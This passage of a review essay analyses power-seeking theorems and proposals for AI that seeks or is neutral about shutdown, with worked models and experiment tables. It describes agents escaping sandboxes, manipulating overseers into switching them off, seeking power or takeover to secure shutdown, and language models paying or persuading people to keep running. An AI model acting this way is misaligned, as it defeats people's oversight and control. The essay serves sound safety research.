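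Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Engineers could define it as computing use below a threshold, and train for it by giving a large reward whenever the AI presses a shutdown button. But the AI might come to care about the button itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the off-switch so it could keep pressing it.

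They also expect such an AI to avoid what they call entrenchment. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it might be 99.999% sure of success, but it could raise that figure by making more or counting again, so it always has a reason to use more resources. An AI that has shut down cannot do any of this. An AI that aims to shut down also cannot wrongly believe that it has already done so, since anything that is thinking must still exist.

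This argument covers only doubts that come after the attempt. Before trying to shut down, the AI can still doubt that the attempt will work or that people will leave it off, and it can spend resources reducing those doubts.

The best-known objection comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who warned in 2015 that an AI with the goal of being shut down would manipulate people into switching it off. If its owners ask for cute pictures of animals, it might produce disturbing ones until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, because the AI is then off and its designers can try again with a better environment. The designers could, for example, respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running for a while with too little computing power to do anything. Goldstein and Robinson say the objection is decisive only if critics can show that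 no effective environment is possible.

That puts the burden of proof in an odd place for a safety measure. Designers can learn from a system that produces a disturbing picture, but a more capable system might start by doing something irreversible.

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge several other limits. Their proposal does not help with an AI that has secretly learned another goal and behaves well in tests so that people will release it. An AI that wants shutdown may resist attempts to remove that goal, because losing it would make shutdown less likely. If manipulation makes these systems too inconvenient to sell, developers could use them only to test their methods and then deploy systems with ordinary goals, which would have no tripwire.

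### Shutdown first, work second

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) keeps shutdown as the AI's primary goal and adds a secondary goal of helping people if it fails to shut down. Developers can apply any other safety technique to the secondary goal and treat the shutdown goal as a backup.

Conitzer's AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weak, and a simple, fast shutdown button sits between them. Every worrying capability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, engineers could set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit will release it. An AI that gained free access to the web could then shut down at once. To catch an AI that is learning to manipulate people, they could add puzzles about what people are thinking,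 as long as the puzzles are easier than real manipulation.

The exact wording of the goal matters. An AI that wants to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and one that wants to shut down may find another way to do it, such as blowing up the world, which is Conitzer's example. He suggests asking the AI to shut itself down by pressing the button, preferably quickly and without affecting much else.

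Conitzer also worries that the AI would spend all its time trying to escape. If it put shutdown strictly ahead of work, any chance of escape would outweigh any amount of useful work. The AI therefore needs to value shutdown at some finite amount of work. Suppose that amount is 1,000 hours, so that another hour of trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.1%. Suppose the AI also starts with a 10% chance of being able to solve the escape puzzle, and that an AI with the ability would solve it in any given hour with probability 0.9. After one failed hour, the chance of success in the next is about 1%. After two, it is just under 0.1%, and the AI should get to work. But if the puzzle offered a steady 1% chance every hour, the AI would never start working.

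Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or not at all, because if escape takes years of slow progress, people may come to depend on the AI before it succeeds and disappears.

He also doubts that a trained language model would respect the order of its goals. If training has taught it to complete every objective, it may delay shutdown until it has finished the secondary task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found in *ShutdownMod* (2026) that some current models keep working after they have confirmed that a shutdown request is genuine.

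Conitzer ends with an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. For every dangerous level of capability, four things must hold:

- Some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build the dangerous one.
- That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
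- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose hacking ability becomes dangerous at 8 on some scale, and 5 is enough to open the inner sandbox. Developers get a warning if they test a system at 6, but not if they jump from 4 to 9. The warning also helps only if they heed it. Conitzer fears they might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on, perhaps several times, because they want the work done.

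This proof depends heavily on the assumption that the AI presses the button immediately. That assumption rules out an AI that makes preparations before pressing it, which is the behavior instrumental convergence would lead us to worry about.

### Power sought in order to stop

An AI that wants to shut down and can press its off-button immediately has no use for money, allies or more computing power. But these proposals get useful work out of the AI only while it cannot press the button, and during that time these resources may help it. Conitzer acknowledges that an agent seeking shutdown may gain power while it is unable to shut down, possibly to make shutdown possible.

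Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it runs and nothing once it has stopped, with no discounting. Each attempt to stop takes one step and succeeds with probability p, so the agent needs 1/p steps on average. Alternatively, it can first spend k steps gaining resources that raise the chance of success to q. That takes k + 1/q steps in total, so preparation is worthwhile if

k < 1/p − 1/q.

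| Chance of stopping per attempt now, p | Chance after gaining power, q | Preparation is worthwhile if it takes fewer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 steps (never) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 step |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.9 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 98 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 998 steps |

An agent that can stop easily has almost no reason to seek power. The shutdown proposals depend on making it hard for the agent to stop, which puts it in the lower rows of the table.

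Goldstein and Robinson propose making obedience the easiest way for the agent to get shut down. If the agent can earn its shutdown with n steps of work, it will seek power only if k + 1/q is less than n. This helps as long as n is small, but seeking power becomes more attractive as the owners demand more work for each shutdown.

They also consider the objection that a shutdown goal gives an AI extra motivation to develop dangerous capabilities. They doubt that AIs with other goals would be less motivated, because such capabilities are useful for most goals. The reply is fair, but in making it they accept instrumental convergence for almost everything except survival.

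The agent may also want power so that it can stay shut down. In the power-seeking theorems, no action leads out of a terminal state, but the owners of a real AI can switch it back on. Suppose they do so with probability ρ after each shutdown, and the AI must then run for another n steps before it can shut down again. If its goal covers the time after a restart, it expects to run for n/(1 − ρ) steps in total. It should therefore be willing to take up to nρ/(1 − ρ) extra steps to make a restart impossible. For n = 1,000, that is 1,000 steps if ρ = 0.5 and 9,000 if ρ = 0.9.

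Both proposals discuss disturbing versions of this. Conitzer imagines an AI that launches other powerful AIs before it shuts down so that they can verify the shutdown. It might also help similar AIs to shut down, on the theory that its own choice is evidence that they will help it in return. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that regards every copy of itself as itself and tries to destroy the world so that no copy keeps running. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown may set up defences beforehand so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off, in which case even survival is again a means to its goal.

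Goldstein and Robinson also consider an AI that fears it will get only one attempt at shutdown and decides to disempower humanity first. They think trying to shut down directly would usually be more reliable, since people might block a takeover. If the direct attempt works with probability s, and the takeover works with probability d and then guarantees shutdown, the AI should try directly whenever s is greater than d. However, the unfriendly environment is meant to keep s low. They add that people who notice a takeover attempt can let the AI shut down. But if the AI expects this response, it could start a takeover to get itself switched off, which brings back the problem of manipulation.

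A shutdown goal removes survival from Bostrom's list of convergent means but may leave the others, including resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals. An AI that cannot yet shut itself down may have a use for all of these. An agent that ends its own episodes can therefore be an exception on survival and still behave much as Bostrom's thesis predicts in other respects.

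### Rewarded for approaching the button

A shutdown goal can also give an agent a reason to keep running. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how this could happen if an AI learns its reward from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. An AI that cannot distinguish these motives may learn to reward vegetables for their own sake.

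Common methods for learning a reward have this problem because people judge a situation partly by where it is likely to lead. If an agent is meant to shut down, people will prefer behaviour that brings it closer to the button, and the learned reward may include a bonus for being close.

Suppose the agent is next to the button and gets a bonus b for every step it spends there. It gets a single reward of 100 when it shuts down and no reward after that. The discount rate γ is 0.99. If it presses the button now, it gets b for the current step and 100 on the next, which is worth b + 99. If it stays there and never presses, it gets b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b.

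| Bonus per step next to the button | Value of pressing now | Value of never pressing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 0 | press |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 50 | press |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | tie |
| 5 | 104 | 500 | never press |

A bonus of just over 1% of the shutdown reward is enough to make the agent wait beside the button forever. In general, waiting is better if the bonus b exceeds (1 − γ) times the shutdown reward, so more patient agents need a smaller bonus. The agent resembles the imitation learner that lingers because finishing would end its positive rewards.

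The failure depends on how designers reward shutdown. If the agent received a reward of 100 at every step after shutting down, as the power-seeking theorems would allow, waiting would be better only if the bonus exceeded 100. If the agent instead lost a point for every step it ran and got nothing after shutdown, waiting would be better only if the bonus exceeded 1. The risk is greatest with a one-off reward, which Goldstein and Robinson suggest using to train the agent to press its button.

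Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for an environment with three states. The agent must pass through an unpleasant middle state, with reward −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M, and then wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward gives the middle state just M/20, and the wait is long enough, the best policy under that reward is to stay in the middle state forever. No policy does worse under the true reward, so even a slight confusion of means and ends can be disastrous in such environments. The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues say their precise definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

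Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent that waited just short of the end of a game. It played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key, and finishing would end the game. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned function kept rewarding it for being there.

When engineers write a reward by hand, they can avoid this by rewarding the agent for progress and taking the reward back when it retreats, so that standing still earns nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. It's harder when a program infers the reward from human choices, because nobody decides which part of the reward is for progress.

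### Neutral about how long to run

Another approach is to train agents that do not care when they stop. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Such an agent could be indifferent between a short run and a long one, but a small change would break the tie. If the long run comes to offer one more coin, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown, and if the short run improves instead, the agent may seek shutdown.

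*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. The paper defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random between them. The intended agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Thornley and colleagues do not want it to prefer short runs, since a capable agent might then misbehave on purpose to get itself switched off. This is the manipulation problem that Goldstein and Robinson think designers can manage.

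The training takes place in small grids containing coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent moves onto a button that delays the end. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and for collecting a coin of value c in run i it gets

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, N is how many times it has already chosen this length in the series, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at first, even if the long one offers more coins. The other factor lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often.

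With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that collects everything available gets a reward of 1 for its first run. For its second run, it gets 0.95 if it repeats the same length and 1.05 if it switches. Over a series of 64 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 19 in total, while one that picks the length by tossing a fair coin each time earns about 67.

Choosing one length for the first 32 runs and the other for the last 32 would earn more, just over 100, but the agent cannot follow this schedule because it cannot tell the runs apart. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose evenly between the lengths and collect as much as possible within each.

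They first tested this on simple agents that stored a separate set of action probabilities for every situation. After 131,072 runs, the agents had learned both parts of the behaviour in the grids they trained on. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and new grids. Usefulness is the average share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths, from 0 if it always picks the same one to 1 if it picks two equally often.

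| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, neutrality reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, neutrality reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The neutral agents were also more useful, which Cullen and colleagues did not expect. The ordinary agents did better in the grids they had trained on, so random choices may have kept the neutral agents from memorising those grids.

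This measure of usefulness scores neutral agents generously. If the best short run yields 2 coins and the best long run yields 4, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability gets the maximum score but collects 3 coins on average, a quarter less than it could have.

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A training prompt might ask for a policy memo and offer a score of 7 or 6 for stopping on time, or 10 or 8 for requesting more time. A neutral model should choose randomly between the 7 and the 10.

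A harder test is whether the models would accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one example, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of stopping early, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of stopping late, with a score of 9. It can put effort into cutting the chance of an early stop to 30%, but this lowers the two scores to 3 and 8. The expected score is 6.0 if the model leaves the odds alone and 6.5 if it changes them, so a model that maximises its expected score should change them. A neutral model should not, because doing so lowers its score whether the shutdown comes early or late.

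| Model | Probability of choosing the longer run | Mean probability of paying to run longer | Prompts on which paying is the likeliest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before training | 0.995 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.789 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after training | 0.502 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

The training prompts never involved uncertain shutdown times, so the models generalised to some extent. How often a model pays in practice depends on how its answers are chosen. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never pay. If it samples from its probabilities and has five independent chances to pay, each with probability 0.297, it will pay at least once about 83% of the time. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model still influenced a human overseer to keep it running 47% of the time after training,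 down from 91%.

The test also offers only ways to run for longer, so a model that had become reluctant to interfere with anything would pass it. Llama showed some sign of this. After training, it was reluctant to change the odds even when doing so would have raised its score at both shutdown times. Qwen behaved more as intended, favouring changing the odds when that raised both scores and staying close to indifferent when it lowered neither.

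Neutral agents are a different kind of exception from agents that want to stop, which can be optimal for a reward function in the minority of its orbit. A neutral agent has no complete ranking of outcomes, so no single utility function describes its choices. The power-seeking theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state, but a neutral agent's training reward depends on how often it chose each length in earlier runs, which it cannot see. If it could remember those runs, it could get more reward by switching lengths once, halfway through the series, instead of choosing at random.

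### Planned and unplanned goals

Designers can make shutdown optimal by giving the terminal state the highest reward, and the power-seeking theorems allow this. Choosing such a reward function on purpose is not evidence of how often engineers choose one by accident. Unplanned shutdown-seeking could therefore be rare or common even if Goldstein and Robinson are entirely right.

The neutrality experiments come closer to measuring unplanned goals, because they include agents that nobody trained to be neutral. Agents trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0.000, so they almost always chose the same length in each grid. Before its extra training, Qwen chose the longer run with a probability of 0.995. Neither result necessarily reflects a goal of surviving for its own sake. In the memo example, the longer run also offers the higher score, so a model whose only goal was a good memo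 would choose it too.

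## Counterexamples or predicted exceptions

An agent would refute a power-seeking theorem only if it met all of the theorem's conditions in an environment where the theorem's conclusion was false. The table compares the main cases with those conditions.

| Case | Is the end a true terminal state? | Was ending optimal, and for which reward? | Did the designers want it? | Theorem condition that fails |
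| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man running at a ghost | only on its last life | unknown, as is the size of the time penalty | no | optimality not established |
| Agent that left the room | yes | perhaps only until it learned to navigate | no | optimality not established |
| Ideal agent with negative rewards | yes | yes, for any rewards that are all negative, with death worth zero | a thought experiment | none if the environment is finite: a predicted exception |
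| Pendulum that fell at once | yes | probably, for the shifted reward | no, but the experiment was meant to expose the flaw | finitely many states |
| Imitation learner in a three-state task | yes | for the learned reward, but not the true one | no | another state where the agent can stay |
| Grid agent beside the bad exit | yes | yes, if each step costs 2 | a textbook example | average reward as the objective |
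| Wolf that hit the rock | yes | probably not | no | optimality |
| Road Runner and Q*bert agents | no, they had spare lives | better than the other play they had learned | no | a terminal state |
| AI built to seek shutdown | yes, unless its owners restart it | yes | yes | none: a predicted exception |
| Agents trained to be neutral about run length | yes | they have no preference between lengths | yes | a single reward function over visible states |

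Only the ideal agent and the shutdown-seeking AI can meet all the conditions, and both have reward functions in the minority of their orbits, as the theorems allow.

The imitation learner is not a counterexample, even though its environment is tiny and ending was the best policy for the reward it had learned. The corollary on terminal states requires at least one other state where the agent can stay forever, and this task has none. The only alternative to ending is to move back and forth between the other two states, which is worth the average of their rewards (ignoring the ten-step limit). Ending is better in four of the six arrangements of the rewards 3, 2 and 0, but carrying on is better in four of the six arrangements of 3, 1 and 0. Neither option is better for most arrangements in every orbit, so an agent that ends its run here does not go against what most reward functions favour.

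### The argument from the cases

Someone who thinks these agents count against instrumental convergence could argue as follows:

1. If survival is useful for almost any goal, capable agents will avoid ending their own runs.
2. Engineers gave agents ordinary goals, such as catching sheep or keeping a pendulum upright, and some of the agents ended their runs when they could have carried on.
3. Nobody had given these agents the goal of stopping.
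4. Therefore, either survival is not useful for almost any goal, or capable agents do not pursue what is useful to them.

Boudry's essay for Human Progress reaches a similar conclusion, but from chess engines and chatbots that don't resist shutdown.

A claim about most goals can be true even if some goals favour the opposite. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to kill itself and which can do so immediately. It would be irrational for this agent to protect itself. Gallow doubts much of Bostrom's thesis, but he says such examples don't count against it, because the thesis is about what agents are likely to do. He also proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them, so it's always possible to find more examples on either side.

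Boudry himself reasons this way about animals. He mentions the honeybee, whose sting kills it, and the male praying mantis, which the female may eat after mating. He calls these well-understood exceptions and still holds that evolution gives animals a drive to stay alive.

The agents' goals were also less ordinary than the argument assumes. One of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would delay the delivery. The wolf had a goal of this kind, because its designers penalized it for every second it stayed alive.

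This reply refutes the claim that survival is not a convergent means at all. It is less effective against the claim that survival serves fewer goals than Bostrom supposed. Time penalties are common, and if they often make ending the episode the best policy, the exceptions may not be rare among the rewards that people actually write.

### What could count against the thesis

We should be suspicious of a reply that works against every proposed counterexample. If agents that survive confirm the thesis and agents that stop are just exceptions, it seems nothing could count against the thesis.

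Turner and colleagues proved the power-seeking theorems, so no example that meets the theorems' conditions can refute them. But an observation can show that an environment doesn't meet those conditions, or that someone has described the environment wrongly.

*MDPs are not subjective* argues that the rules of the game, together with engineers' decisions about what the agent observes and which actions it can take, determine how many states there are. Turner is responding to the objection that death by ghost in Pac-Man could be described as an enormous number of terminal states that look alike to us, rather than as one. He accepts that if there were that many, most reward functions would favour dying at once, but says we can check whether the agent's observations distinguish them.

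This makes the count objective for a given agent, but engineers still choose what the agent observes. Suppose the agent in Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment had to type three letters as it shut down, and the final state displayed them. The single shutdown state would become 17,576 states, and most reward functions would then favour shutdown over the right room. But if the engineers' own reward function ignored the letters, the agent's best choice between the two would not change.

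Evidence can count against the claim that real agents will tend to survive and seek power, because the claim depends on which rewards people write and which goals training produces. Suppose researchers took a random sample of 200 reward functions from projects in which an agent could end its own run, left out tasks where ending the run meant success, and worked out the best policy for each of the rest. If ending early was best for half of them, survival would be a poor prediction for capable agents in such projects. It would also count against the claim if capable agents often let their runs end when they could easily have got more of what they were pursuing by continuing.

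The cases in the table cannot replace such a sample, because many of them became known for being strange. A wolf that learns to hunt doesn't attract the same attention. If engineers had trained 10,000 agents that could end their own runs, a dozen well-known cases would be compatible with 1% of the agents doing so, which is 100 cases, or with 50%, which is 5,000.

### From "most" to "likely"

Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where their conditions hold. This treats the reward functions in an orbit as equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to choose some than others.

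Even if all members of an orbit are equally likely, the general result is modest. An appendix to their paper proves that the favoured option is at least as good as the other for at least half of the members of each orbit.

Ending the episode can be more likely to be best than carrying on if the reward functions in an orbit are not equally likely. In the earlier orbit of 1,680 reward functions, ending is strictly best for 321 and something else is strictly better for 1,210. If each of the 321 were about 3.8 times as likely as each of the 1,210, ending would be as likely to be best as carrying on. In an environment where the agent could settle in a thousand states with different rewards, the factor would have to be at least 999.

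If the end is worth zero, a large enough time penalty overcomes even a factor of 999, and this holds in an environment of any size.

*Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, uses "most" in another sense, calling a type of strategy convergent if the best policies for most compactly describable goals are likely to be of that type. This definition reflects the goals people write better than a count of permutations does, because almost all members of a large orbit are arbitrary lists of numbers that nobody would write down. But it doesn't clearly favour survival, because a goal that rewards ending the run, such as "lose a point for every step until the run ends", is about as short as one that rewards continuing it, such as "gain a point for every step until the run ends".

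Turner and colleagues also suggest that it may be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, even for designers who are trying to. On this view, the count shows how small a target the designers have to hit. Suppose they want an agent that shuts down. They write the intended reward function with probability a, and otherwise get a random member of its orbit. In the orbit of 1,680, the agent carries on against their wishes with probability

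0.72 × (1 − a).

This is 36% if a = 0.5 and 7% if a = 0.9. In this model, the designers' accuracy matters at least as much as the count.

Real mistakes are not random permutations, however. In the pendulum experiment, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward but left the terminal state at zero. This changed the numbers themselves instead of only rearranging them, so no permutation of the original rewards produces the new reward function, and it belongs to a different orbit.

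Boudry's essay may contain the same kind of mistake. To prevent AI systems from resisting shutdown, he suggests setting their reward function to zero if they resist. This would deter an agent that normally earns positive rewards. But an agent that loses a point at every step would be better off with zero, so it would have a reason to resist.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the theorems' "designer neutrality". He says we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make, and that learning what might happen if they used no judgement would show at most that they should use some. He accepts that choosing the right reward function may be difficult, but says this needs its own argument.

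Episode-ending agents provide some evidence that it is difficult to write a reward that produces the intended behavior. Several teams wanted an agent that would keep going but wrote rewards that favored ending the episode. But these mistakes made the agents less likely to survive, while the argument about power-seeking requires mistakes that make survival more likely.

### Do permutations explain anything?

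In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". His example is an agent that assigns 3 to the terminal state and less to everything else. The agent shuts down because it maximises its own values. Most permutations of those values favour carrying on, but this has no influence on what the agent does.

Thorstad thinks the count is most naturally read as a claim about luck. On this reading, the agent could easily have had any of the permuted values, so if we train many agents like it, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He replies that this depends on how agents get their values, and Turner and colleagues do not model how agents learn values.

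Thorstad compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four values can be arranged in 24 ways, and helping has the highest value in only six of them. Adding more crimes to the list would make this fraction smaller, but the person would be no more likely to commit one.

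The comparison is persuasive for agents that learn their values from plenty of good evidence, as most people do. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The comparison is less persuasive for agents whose goals come from a few numbers an engineer chose, because a single change to those numbers can reverse the goal, as the pendulum experiment showed.

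The count may still be useful to an observer who does not know how an agent got its values and so has no reason to think the agent learned them well. But anyone who knows which rewards the engineers wrote, or how training went, should use that information instead.

Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their formal measure, POWER, covers any ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Even if every capable agent kept itself running, we would need a further argument to show that they were dangerous.

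### Dreamland

In his other main objection, Thorstad replaces the terminal state of the eight-state environment with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If the agent can also stay put in each state, a Dreamland with three states already contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem on keeping options open then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland over each room at every discount rate. Dreamland's advantage can grow if it has more states.

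Suppose Dreamland has n states, the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and all rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If we ignore the option of alternating between the two left states, the agent can settle in any of n + 3 states, and each is equally likely to be the best. The best state is therefore in Dreamland with probability n/(n + 3). But if all Dreamland states share a single reward, as they might for an agent that is indifferent between them, they count as only one option. The probability that Dreamland is best is then 1/4, whatever its size.

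| States in Dreamland | Chance that Dreamland is best, separate rewards | Chance that Dreamland is best, one shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 27 | 90% | 25% |
| 297 | 99% | 25% |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, we could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same, they give up the kind of counting that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

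Accepting that most reward functions favour Dreamland is less of a problem than Thorstad suggests. Turner already accepts that most reward functions would favour dying if there were enough distinguishable kinds of death. Dreamland also wouldn't remove the danger from a particular agent. An agent rewarded for making paperclips and not for counting sheep will stay out, however many sheep there are. Adding Dreamland changes the proportion of reward functions that favour harmless behaviour without changing what this agent should do.

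This answer saves the theorem, but it also supports Thorstad's complaint about permutations. The chance that Dreamland is best rises from 25% in the first row of the table to 99% in the last, without any change to the paperclip agent.

A better reply is to count only outcomes that realistic goals distinguish. Few goals distinguish one imaginary sheep from another, but many distinguish between the things an agent could bring about in the world if it kept running, so continuing to run keeps its advantage over both shutdown and Dreamland. The reply is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about what agents will care about, which can't be derived from the symmetries of the environment.

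### Gallow's weaker convergence

Gallow asks how much of the thesis remains if we know almost nothing about what an agent wants. He represents the agent's desires by assigning a number to every way the world might turn out. He draws these numbers independently at random, with the same average for every outcome and no bias towards high or low values. An action is convergent in his weak sense if the agent chooses it from n options with probability above 1/n.

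In a one-off choice between two actions, neither is convergent. The agent is exactly as likely to prefer dying to surviving as the reverse. With three or more actions, a bias appears, but it favours actions that leave less to chance. If the random desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected value is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. An action with one certain outcome has the full spread σ. If an action has four equally likely outcomes, good and bad ones partly cancel, and the spread is only σ/2. Actions with a wider spread are more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

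This bias can favour ending a run. Suppose an agent can quit, with one certain result, or carry on in either of two ways, each with four equally likely results that the other options cannot produce. Quitting then has about a 40% chance of being the best option, compared with 30% for each way of carrying on. Gallow observes that if a superintelligent agent is new and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending its life.

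He also proves that, in a realistic one-off choice between n actions, the agent chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). So if an agent with random desires has two ways to continue and one way to stop, it stops with a probability of at least 1/4.

These results don't contradict the power-seeking theorems, because the theorems are about choices that lead to further choices. If quitting leads to one certain outcome, carrying on leads to a later choice between two others, and each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, then the agent carries on with probability 2/3. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, and another towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards survival as such, self-improvement or gathering resources. The bias towards later choices favours survival in some decisions, but a path that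 ends sooner can also offer more choices.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. He grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, but finds it reasonable to think that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

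### Tarsney's partial vindication

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is somewhat more favorable to the thesis. Tarsney calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery, and says an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. He considers an agent with random goals, for which each outcome is as likely as any other to be valued at a given level. If one position offers all the lotteries of another plus some extra ones, this agent is more likely to choose the first.

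Survival fits this pattern if we idealise by assuming that a living agent can get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. A dead agent can't act, so only that lottery is available to it. Survival therefore offers everything that death does and usually more, and an agent might even take a risk or give something up to survive.

Many agents that ended their own episodes were in environments where this idealisation fails. The wolf could not get the same result by standing still as by hitting the rock, because it lost points every second. Survival gave the wolf more options, but none of them stopped the time penalty. Tarsney's result about larger sets of lotteries therefore does not apply to the wolf.

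Tarsney acknowledges that real options will rarely, if ever, be neatly ordered by power, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two positions, which can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can promote one outcome to a probability of 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should prefer the veto, because it then gets a good outcome for certain instead of 92% of the time. An agent that cares about only one outcome should prefer to promote it, because this gives a 25% chance of success instead of the 11% it would have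 with the veto. We can't tell which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney therefore finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little. It predicts more if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract an agent with almost any goal, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by seeking it. If future agents instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will be risky and will rule out other things they might want, such as a quiet life.

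He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it, and says these systems could predictably turn out to be averse to seeking power. But he points out that the thesis doesn't have to predict much to be worrying, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough.

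## From optimal agents to trained ones

Optimal behaviour, like random goals, is an idealisation in this debate. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents, but warned that their mathematics does not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

An appendix to their paper shows how learning can change the conclusion. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent goes left or right and then picks one of several actions, whose number is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, nearly every action leads to one terminal state, but two rare actions lead to two others.

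An optimal agent can choose among three outcomes on the right and two on the left. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, its POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can reach only one outcome on the right, with an average reward of 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which averages the reward the agent would get under the best policy it knows. By that measure, staying alive may give an agent very little POWER early in training, even if it would give a skilled agent a lot in the same environment.

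### Reward as a training signal

Even a highly competent agent might not pursue the reward that its designers wrote. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), Turner concluded from the theorems that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. He imagined an agent that optimises a "specified or learned objective function". A specified objective is the reward function that the designers wrote, while a learned objective is whatever the agent comes to pursue through training.

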